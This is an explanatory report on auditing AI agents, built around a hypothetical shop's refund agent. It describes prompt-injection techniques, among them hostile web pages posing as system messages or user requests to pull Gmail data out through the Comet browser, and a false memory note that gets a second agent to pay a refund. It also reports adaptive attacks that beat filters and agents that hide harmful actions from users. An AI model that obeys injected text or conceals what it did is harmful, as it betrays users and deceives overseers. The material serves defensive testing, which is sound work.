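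Inquiry, observation and inspection failed to expose the error in the checklist answer because each relied on the shop's assumption that every amount was in dollars. The flaw lets through at most $60 more per refund than the shop intended, so the auditor might rate its severity as low. If the shop started selling in Kuwaiti dinars, which are worth more than $3 each, the same flaw would let through refunds of over $600.

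Re-performance takes more time than the other methods, and an auditor who also forgot about currencies would have repeated the shop's mistake. Re-performance also depends on good records. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises organisations that deploy agents to keep audit logs where appropriate so that they can investigate incidents. An auditor needs the same logs to reconstruct six months of refunds.

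An auditor needs to run each test of the payment check only once, because ordinary code gives the same result for the same input. A language model may ignore the instructions in a hostile email on one run and follow them on the next, so the auditor has to repeat those tests and analyze the results statistically.

### A public account of an agent audit

Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how the security firm tested the Comet browser in April 2025, before its launch. Perplexity, the AI company that makes Comet, hired the firm to do the work. Comet's assistant can read the page a user is viewing, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would. If the user is logged in to an email account, the assistant can access the emails.

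The firm's threat model divided the product into two zones. One was the user's computer, which holds browser profiles, cookies (small files that can keep a user logged in) and browsing data. The other was Perplexity's servers, which host the chat and agent sessions. The testers then identified the tools that carry data between the zones, such as those that fetch web pages and control the browser. This gave them a specific attack to try, in which a hostile page could get the assistant to collect private data from a logged-in account and send it elsewhere.

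In every test, a user asked the assistant to summarise a page controlled by an attacker who wanted the user's Gmail messages. The testers succeeded with five exploits, which drew on four techniques: disguising the page's hostile instructions as guidance on how to summarise it, a security check, a system message or a request from the user. Several exploits combined techniques. In one, a fake user request gave the assistant "permission" to share personal data, and instructions on a second page then relied on that permission.

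Small changes in wording can change the result of such a test. One exploit used a fake warning that contained accidental misspellings. When the testers corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had tried only the corrected version would have recorded that the assistant resisted the attack.

Trail of Bits makes five recommendations for companies that build AI products, including mapping data flows before launch and regularly testing the product against a library of injection techniques. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the firm with helping to "identify and close these gaps before launch".

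Someone deciding whether to trust Comet would need more than this public summary. It shows that the attacks worked in April 2025, because the testers carried them out. The claim that the gaps were closed comes from Perplexity, the client, and the summary includes no retest results to support it. It also omits severity ratings, the number of attempts behind each success, and the requirements Comet had to meet. Trail of Bits calls the work an audit, but the published account states no criteria, so it describes something closer to adversarial testing guided by a good threat model. A private report to Perplexity could contain all of this, but a customer couldn't rely on it without seeing it.

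### How much the auditor can see

An auditor's access limits what any of these methods can find. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and look at the outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the internals, which are the source code for ordinary software and the weights for a language model (the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to logs or the ability to test the model with a filter switched off.

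A black-box tester would find the shop's currency flaw only if they thought to request a refund in pounds, while a reviewer with the payment code could see that the comparison ignores currency. The shop can show an auditor its own code, instructions and logs, but not the weights of a model it rents. An audit of the support agent could therefore combine white-box access to the refund check with black-box access to the model that reads the emails.

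*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors miss too much if they can examine only a model's outputs. An auditor who can only send inputs has to guess which ones might cause a failure, and can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, study what happens inside the model when it misbehaves, or train it slightly further to see whether its refusals hide a dangerous ability. The paper also recommends access to the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results, which would show auditors where to look. It calls for audit reports to state what access the auditor had, because the tests an auditor can run depend heavily on that access.

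*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, works whatever the model's internal design, and carries less risk than handing over the internals. The paper leaves open when auditors need more access, so the two positions conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Its claim that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice is too strong for agents, because the results reflect only the inputs and configuration that the auditor tried, and the shop's customers may encounter others.

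Auditors of the leading AI developers have received little of the access that Casper and colleagues called for. As of December 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and only a few had early or privileged access. Some work with government institutes included access to internal documents or to the reasoning text that a model produces before its answer. Grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers' public reports sometimes did not name them. One of the more thorough evaluations was a review by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

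A contract clause described in the Department of Defense's CMMC rule requires defence contractors to give government assessors full access to their facilities, systems and personnel. But AI developers have good reasons to guard their models' weights, since a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues therefore discuss technical, physical and legal protections for deeper audits.

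### Accurate findings that mislead

An auditor with excellent access can still write a report that is accurate about what it covers but misleading about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens at AI developers, and each has a counterpart at the shop.

The auditor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system, an error called portfolio blindness. A developer has many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. The shop might submit its customer-facing agent for audit while its warehouse staff use an older copy that can refund $2,000 and has no email filter. A favourable report on the customer-facing agent would be true, but a business partner might think it covers both. To prevent this, the auditor can ask for a list of every agent the shop runs and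 say in the report which ones the audit did not cover.

Configuration drift occurs when the system in use differs from the one the auditor examined. The model may be the same while the instructions, filters, data sources or tools have changed. If the shop first lets the agent change delivery addresses in September, a report covering March to August contains no evidence about that tool. Drift can also exist on the day of the test, if the shop's test copy has a stricter filter than the live agent. An auditor should compare the two and record the settings. This is more important when results are published long after the tests. Trail of Bits, for example, published its account of Comet ten months after testing it.

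Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. Suppose the shop adds a finance agent that settles disputes by reading the support agent's notes. The support agent can't approve large refunds, and the finance agent never reads customers' emails, so each passes its own audit. An attacker then sends an email that leads the support agent to note "manager has agreed to a full refund", and the finance agent pays. Auditing a part alone can also overstate the risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the overall risk low, which an audit of the model alone would miss.

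The last error is drawing the boundary in the wrong place. A developer may protect its public service well but leave its training systems or stored weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. At the shop, an auditor might test the agent's email interface thoroughly but never look at the engineers' code repository. If the repository contains the key to the payment processor, a thief can use it to issue refunds and bypass the agent and its $200 limit.

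Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors of leading AI developers should assess the company as a whole. Some of them work for organisations that conduct such assessments, and so have an interest in larger audits. The argument is persuasive for a company with dozens of models and a large internal operation. For a shop with two agents, an auditor could check most of the same things by tracing every route to the refund money, including routes that bypass the agent.

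### Self-scores and outside assessments of defence contractors

An audit is worth its cost only if outsiders reach different answers from those the organisation would have given. The best published comparison comes from US defence contractors, because companies and government assessors score the same 110 security requirements. These requirements, from NIST SP 800-171, cover areas such as login procedures, encryption and logging. A contractor that meets all of them scores 110. Contractors lose several points for each serious gap, so scores can fall well below zero.

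In the Code of Federal Regulations, *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2022) assigns a confidence level of "Low" to a company's self-assessment because the company generated the score itself. In a medium assessment under a Department of Defense methodology, government staff review the security plan's description of how the company meets each requirement. A high assessment is more thorough and takes place on site or remotely.

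The government's assessors work for the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC). In Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*, John Ellis, an official at DIBCAC's parent agency, said that only 25% of the companies in about 300 assessments met all 110 requirements. The assessments began in 2019, after the compliance deadline of December 31, 2017 (DIBCAC, 2020). But Ellis saw many very high scores in the government's database, which then held about 20,000 companies, and he worried that some companies were not doing what they claimed.

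The gap is probably real, but these figures can't establish its size because DIBCAC did not choose companies at random. According to the Department of Defense, the centre had assessed 357 entities by October 2024 and gives priority to contractors on critical programmes, to cyber threats and incidents, and to requests from the department's leaders. Choosing companies after incidents could make the sample less secure than average, while including the largest contractors, which have bigger security budgets, could make it more secure.

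The figures also measure different things. Ellis compared the share of assessed companies that got a perfect result with a general impression that scores across the database were high. A company that missed one minor requirement would be among the 75% without a perfect result, but could still deserve a high score. A stronger study would publish each company's self-score beside the assessors' score, with the dates of both.

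A company's claimed score can be far from its actual one. *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression* (2026), by DTC, a firm that publishes compliance resources for contractors, describes how MORSE Corp claimed a score of 104 when its actual score was −142. The company paid $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. This is a single, conspicuous legal case, so it does not show how large the typical error is.

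The requirements that companies failed suggest that dishonesty isn't the only cause. *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) ‐ Assessments* (Henderson and Spence, 2022) lists the ten that assessors most often found unmet. The first is using cryptography validated to a federal standard. A company that encrypts its files could sincerely answer "yes" without noticing that its product lacks the validation. The second is requiring more than a password at login, and the ninth is testing the company's ability to respond to incidents. A team that has never tested its response can easily believe it is ready, as with the shop's remembered shutdown procedure.

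In a survey from CyberSheath, a compliance company, 65% of contractors reported high confidence in their own assessments in 2026, down from 94% in 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Their mean self-score was 51 out of 110. MeriTalk reports from the same research that 63% of those with a third-party assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. Nearly all had hired outside help to prepare, so this pass rate is a poor guide to how unprepared companies would do.

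Outside assessments can also be wrong. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025) warns that, if the department does not authorise private assessors properly, it can't be sure they are qualified. Assessments are also expensive for small companies. GAO cites official estimates from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type of assessment. In July 2026, the department suspended the phase of CMMC that would have required independent reviews, saying they would cost companies too much.

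The contractor figures give no error rate for AI agents. Most of the 110 requirements concern familiar technology, and contractors had years to learn what they meant. Resistance to prompt injection is harder to judge, so assessors of agents may disagree more often than assessors of password rules do. The figures also measure compliance, not break-ins, so they can't show how many attacks an outside assessment prevents. The reasons for inflated self-scores still apply to agents, because the shop's team can also misread a requirement, trust an untested control or worry about losing a contract. Nobody appears to have measured how often teams that build agents make these mistakes.

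## How can an auditor test an agent that behaves differently from run to run?

The support agent can respond differently to the same hostile email because, at each step, its language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running the model usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One passed test is therefore very weak evidence that the agent resists the attack. The auditor has to repeat the attack many times, count how often it succeeds, and work out how high the true success rate could still be.

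### How much a clean result can rule out

Suppose every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and no attempt affects another. One attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely. The auditor can look for the value of p at which n failures in a row would have only a 5% chance, and treat anything higher as implausible. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

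p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen attempts the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single passed test rules out only attack success rates above 95%. In the shop's June test, 50 hostile emails produced no refunds, but the success rate could still be nearly 6%. If the auditor sends 300 emails and again sees no refund, the upper bound on the rate falls to about 1%. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but 300 attempts can't establish that. One refund in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6% and give the auditor a working attack to study.

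A 1% attack success rate is worse than it sounds, because sending email costs an attacker almost nothing. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. To reduce that chance to 1%, the shop would have to lower the success rate to about 0.01% per attempt, and the auditor would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to demonstrate it. A daily cap on refunds would be far easier to test.

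### Why real attempts don't follow the formula

Attempts on a real model are not fully independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark at one, ten and 100 attempts. The table compares these results with what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate. It also includes the Opus 5 figures that Schneier on Security quotes and a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, staff tried attacks with five different goals, 25 times each.

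| Test | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| CAISI's five goals | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |

The measured figures are lower, probably because the average hides large differences between scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 5%, so the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. But the attacker would almost always succeed in the weak half and never in the other, so the overall figure would be about 50%. A company whose agent resembles the weak half should still expect an attacker to succeed within 100 attempts.

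An auditor should therefore report a rate for each scenario as well as the average. CAISI recommends this because successful attacks also differ in the harm they do. The five attack goals it tested ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. At the shop, the auditor should count wrongly paid refunds separately from leaked home addresses.

Repeating a few scenarios many times can also make the upper bound look tighter than it is. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, a setting in its coding agent Claude Code. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound would be 0.4%. But runs of the same scenario tend to resemble one another, and if only the 72 scenarios count as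 independent, the bound is 4.1%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then tried an attack aimed at this product and succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

### Attackers who adapt

Rehberger's result doesn't contradict the arithmetic, because the bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. An auditor who samples 300 emails at random from a collection can draw conclusions about the rest of that collection, but an attacker can write an email unlike any in it.

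CAISI measured how much difference this makes in a study it published in January 2025. It used AgentDojo, a public test framework in which an agent works on a legitimate task and encounters data that contains an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. The agent ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

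Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model. They used a random subset of the tasks in a simulated office and tested the attacks on tasks they had set aside, because they could otherwise have tailored the attacks to a few familiar tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and workplace-chat environments that they weren't designed for. Thousands more runs of the old attack would have made the 11% estimate more precise, but wouldn't have shown that a different attack could succeed far more often.

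Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in the testing of published defences. They took 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's restrictions) and designed attacks tailored to each one. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against two defences that rely on special instructions to the model, the success rate rose from as little as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks to over 95% with the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%.

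The study also tested four filters of the kind the shop uses to screen its email. Attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. The automated attacker received each filter's confidence score as feedback, which a stranger emailing the shop wouldn't get. Nasr and colleagues also assumed an attacker with a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. Their percentages are therefore a poor forecast of losses at a small shop. The researchers still see some value in filters because they can stop unsophisticated attacks.

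Whether an auditor should rely on human or automated attackers is less clear than it was in 2025. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human participants collectively succeeded every time. In 2026, OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, on scenarios absent from its training. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of them against GPT-5.1, while human red-teamers succeeded on only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). GPT-Red also achieved all three of its goals against an AI agent running a working vending machine, including getting a price cut to $0.50. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so the shop's auditor can't use it. A sensible audit plan would combine whatever automated attacker the auditor has with people who know the shop's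 business.

### What public competitions have found

A competition can attract far more attackers than an auditor could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built with 22 models, across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Attacks that participants placed in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

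The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that hadn't taken part. With one attempt per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, most models broke their rules in nearly all scenarios. These rates are high partly because the organisers had already discarded the failed attacks. They are a reasonable guide to what an attacker with a good collection of attacks can do, but they poorly predict the effect of an average hostile email.

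Gray Swan's later competition shows why an auditor should count the scenarios in which attacks succeed as well as the successful attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes also rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. The increase would have slowed if participants had been running out of workable attacks.

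The competition's attackers had some advantages over real ones. They could read the conversation up to the point of attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn, and it didn't study attackers who adjust their approach over several turns. A few skilled participants also accounted for a disproportionate share of the results, so the attempts weren't a random sample.

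The source of an auditor's attacks can matter more than their number. When the organisers replayed successful attacks on other models, those that had worked on strong models worked widely. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

Testing with free, published attacks can therefore mislead an auditor. The organisers published 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen but not on any closed-source model, meaning one whose developer doesn't release the weights. If the shop rents a closed-source model and tests its agent with these 95 attacks, it will probably record no successes, and the formula will give an upper bound of 3.1%. That bound would be almost worthless, even though the arithmetic is correct, because the organisers had chosen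 attacks that fail on such models.

### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic's models had the lowest attack success rates published by July 2026. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, Opus 4.8 failed 0.5% of the time at one attempt and 5.5% of the time within 15, and Opus 5 did better. Muse Spark was the most resistant model from any other developer, at 16.5% within 15 attempts. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

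In OpenAI's figures, a model's failure rate depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The 0.05% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from GPT-Red's direct injections, and OpenAI uses GPT-Red's attacks to train its models, so Sol had learned to resist this attacker. On the company's hardest test of direct injection, Sol fails one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier. On Gray Swan's indirect attacks, however, its failure rate within 15 attempts was 20.0%, only slightly below the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

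Results also change when the attacker can continue a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* covers Cisco's tests of 15 models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of the single prompts and 24.7% of the longer attacks, while Claude Opus 4.6 failed on 3.6% and 16.2%. Three Amazon models did better in the longer tests, so an auditor can't calculate the failure rate for longer attacks by multiplying the single-prompt rate by a fixed factor. Cisco, which sells security products, tested base models without the tools and filters of a finished agent. The results still matter to the shop because a customer can reply to the support agent's emails and the agent keeps notes on earlier exchanges.

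### Running the tests on the support agent

The threat model determines which outcomes the auditor counts. For the support agent, these might be an unauthorised refund, the disclosure of another customer's address and a false note in memory. The auditor then writes hostile emails for some of the agent's tasks and holds back other tasks for the final test, as CAISI did. The shop shouldn't see the held-back material before the retest, because its engineers could then block those particular emails without fixing the underlying weakness.

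The auditor also has to decide before testing what counts as a successful attack. In most of the later Gray Swan competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. Some robust models took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, but the attack often didn't count because the reply failed to hide it. The shop would lose $200 whether or not the agent mentioned the refund, so its auditor should count every unauthorised payment. Payment records are more reliable evidence than another model's opinion of what happened, since Nasr and colleagues warn that models used as judges can be fooled too.

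The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. The competition's 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts. Participants saw how the agent responded before choosing which attacks to submit for judging, and the same successes were 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. A reader can't tell how well the agent did from either percentage alone, so an audit report needs to give both the number of successes and the number it was divided by.

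An attack that works once may fail when the auditor tries it again. When the organisers reran attacks on the models they had beaten, many of the attacks didn't work reliably, though those on models in the Claude and GPT families still succeeded at least half the time. An auditor who finds an attack email that works should rerun it many times and report how often it succeeds. A failed rerun doesn't cancel the finding, because the attack has already worked once.

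Adversarial tests also need containment, such as a test copy that can't reach the live payment service or send real email, because a compromised agent may act on any system it can access. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had reached real organisations.

### Automated review of code and settings

Sending hostile emails tests the agent's behaviour from outside, so it can easily miss a payment key that an engineer left in a settings file, or a tool with access to every folder on the server. Software can look for such weaknesses directly, and two research tools from 2026 do so in different ways.

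*AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner that reads an agent's code and configuration without running the agent. Its 57 rules cover all ten risks on OWASP's agentic list. The scanner traces untrusted text through a tool's code to check whether it reaches a dangerous operation, such as running a program. It also looks for exposed passwords and keys, excessive permissions and unsafe connections to outside tools. It took less than a second to check 22,009 lines of code, so a team could run it on every change.

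The developers tested the scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11, with no false alarms. The developers built the benchmark themselves, so the comparison probably favours the kinds of flaw they wrote rules for. They say the tool mainly covers Python code, can't follow data from one function to another, and doesn't test whether a model resists hostile text. It would be unlikely to catch the shop's currency error, because comparing an amount with 200 is ordinary code. Despite its name, Agent Audit is closer to a vulnerability scan than to a formal audit.

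Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, go further by running the agent. AgentLens works in three stages:

- It reads the code and settings and draws a map of the agent's components, the connections between them, their possible weaknesses and the safeguards around them.
- It searches the map for paths from places where outsiders can supply text to operations that could do damage. A language model then writes a test for each path.
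- It runs the test as a conversation of up to five turns and checks whether a security violation occurred. Human experts review the findings.

In the shop's case, an incoming email might reach the refund tool through the agent's memory. A scanner could flag a weakness in the memory code, but the auditor would have to test the running agent to find out whether an email can exploit that weakness to get a refund.

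In tests on five popular open-source coding agents, AgentLens generated 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, taking about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve have received identifiers in the public CVE catalogue of known software flaws. Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the tool missed, because no complete list of flaws exists for those five agents.

To estimate what AgentLens misses, the researchers tested it on 20 vulnerabilities that others had already reported in another agent, OpenClaw. It found 15, missed five and raised no false alarms. The language model inside AgentLens, working alone, found none in one run and two in each of two other runs, so most of the improvement seems to come from the map and the structured tests. Twenty cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the result is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from about a half to nine-tenths. The model may also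 have read about some of these vulnerabilities during training.

Lv and colleagues, who developed AgentLens, compared it with Agent Audit on two agents. AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities in Langflow and eight in Aider, while Agent Audit confirmed none in Langflow and three in Aider. Agent Audit had flagged dummy keys in test files, for example, which were harmless when the software ran. Agent Audit's developers also ran their own comparison, so neither result comes from a neutral party. It is still plausible that AgentLens does better, since it can discard a suspicion that it fails to confirm.

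AgentLens's results also vary, because a language model writes its tests. In five runs on Aider with the same map, it confirmed seven vulnerabilities four times and eight once. An auditor who ran it only once could miss a vulnerability that a second run would find. A confirmed vulnerability also means only that the flaw can be triggered in the tested conversation. In one Aider case, the violation required a user to approve a request. AgentLens doesn't estimate how often a stranger's attack would succeed, so it can't replace the repeated trials.

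AgentLens assumes a trusted auditor who is "typically a maintainer or in-house security engineer" and can read all the code, instructions and settings. Such a person would be doing an internal audit or a review, depending on whether they are responsible for the system. An outside auditor could use the same method if the shop granted the same access. AgentLens also cautions that its findings may not carry over from coding agents to other kinds, such as a support agent that handles refunds.

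### What to test again after a change

A change to the system usually affects only some test results, so an auditor who records which parts of the system each result depends on can decide what to retest. In every hostile-email test, it helps to log both the request the model sent to the payment service and what the service did. If engineers later change only the payment code, the logged requests are still valid.

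| Change | Results that still count | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces the model | Tests and records of the refund limit | All hostile-email tests, with new attacks as well as old ones |
| Engineers rewrite the agent's instructions | Tests and records of the refund limit | Hostile-email tests for every outcome that matters |
| The shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses | Tests and records of the refund limit | Attacks that aim at address changes, combinations with older tools, and a sample of earlier attacks |
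| The shop replaces its email filter | Tests of the payment code, and of the model with the filter off | Hostile emails sent through the whole system |
| Engineers change the payment code | Records of what the model requested | Refund limits, approvals and currencies |

Retesting takes the most work when the model changes. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than the previous version, so an auditor who reran only those attacks would have recorded an improvement. But CAISI's new attacks then reached an 81% success rate. A retest after a model change therefore needs new attacks, even if the developer says the new model is safer.

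Changes that look minor can have large effects. In Cisco's tests of the model Grok 4.1 Fast, turning on reasoning mode cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 88.3% to 43.5%. Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model documentation that disclosed this kind of variation, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The auditor should record such settings along with the model's name, and the shop should treat a change in them as a change to the agent.

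A new tool gives the same model a different kind of material to read and different actions to take. VentureBeat compared Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 in different settings. In a coding environment, an adaptive attacker succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards. In a browser, the figure was about 31% before safeguards. If the shop let its support agent open links in customers' emails, the earlier tests would be of little use for estimating the new risk.

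The auditor also has to decide how many attempts a retest needs. If a change raised the success rate to 5%, 59 attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. That would be enough for a small edit to the instructions, while a new model or tool would need the full 300. Smaller increases take more attempts to detect. Cisco proposes holding back any model whose failure rate on the most successful types of attack rises by more than three percentage points. With 300 attempts before a change and 300 after it, a rise from 2% to 5% is barely distinguishable from chance, so applying Cisco's rule reliably would require larger samples.

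Some retests should happen even when the shop has changed nothing, because attackers keep finding new methods and a clean result covers only the attacks the auditor knew at the time. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes security evaluations as a "continuously moving target". Gray Swan has rerun its competition repeatedly, most recently in August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). An auditor can add any available attacks from recent rounds to the shop's regular tests.

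## How independent does the auditor have to be?

An auditor can run good tests and still report the results too favorably. The company under audit usually chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor who wants to keep the shop as a client can make the results look better without lying, by leaving the warehouse copy of the agent out of scope, testing with published attacks that the model already resists, or rating the missing cap on refunds as a medium problem instead of a serious one.

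Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough, because the auditor may still expect future work to depend on it. They also want limits on selling consulting to audit clients, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. Auditors of the leading AI developers may struggle to stay below such a limit because they have so few possible clients. Auditors also need a developer's cooperation to examine its next model, so even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to soften a harsh finding.

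### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how much payment matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, factories with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions on three visits and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off those who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

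Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly selected about half for a new arrangement, which ran for two years and had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
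- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of these plants, without warning the auditors.

Auditors working under the old arrangement reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat readings showed that 59% exceeded it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old arrangement falsely showed compliance. The new arrangement cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more violations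 at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their pollution readings were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Water pollution fell, but air pollution did not clearly change. The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so accurate reports exposed those plants to the greatest risk.

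### What carries over to security audits

The most useful finding for a buyer of security audits is that firms that worked under both arrangements were more honest when the plant could no longer choose or pay them. Picking a reputable auditor therefore doesn't remove the conflict of interest. The experiment can't show which part of the package had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but Duflo and colleagues did not randomise it separately.

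Repeat testing would transfer well to some parts of an agent audit. A second tester could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests. The two testers' results should agree exactly for the refund limit. For hostile emails, both testers would need many attempts on the same version of the model, so the second couldn't wait long. In Gujarat, the typical repeat came ten days after the original reading.

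The experiment differs from a security audit in other ways too. A pollution auditor measures a concentration and compares it with a legal limit, while a security auditor has to decide which attacks to try and how serious a weakness is. The client also helps to set the scope of a security audit, so the shop could still offer only its best-behaved agent to a randomly assigned auditor. A new auditor needs time to learn how the shop's systems fit together, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is costly. Finally, the plants cleaned up because a regulator with real powers read the reports, so an honest auditor may change little if nobody acts on the shop's report.

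Insurers, regulators, business customers or an industry levy could pay for AI audits instead. Brundage and colleagues think insurers deserve particular attention because they profit from estimating risk accurately. An insurer that also sold certificates would have a competing reason to approve more customers. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these payment arrangements because few studies have tested them.

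### Grading independence

Rules often treat independence as something an auditor either has or lacks. In guidance from September 2026, for example, the UK government asks for testers who are independent of the project team but doesn't say how independent. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading every audit from 0 to 3 on each of three points: who controls the auditor, which components an AI auditor shares with the audited system, and whether someone could have altered the evidence.

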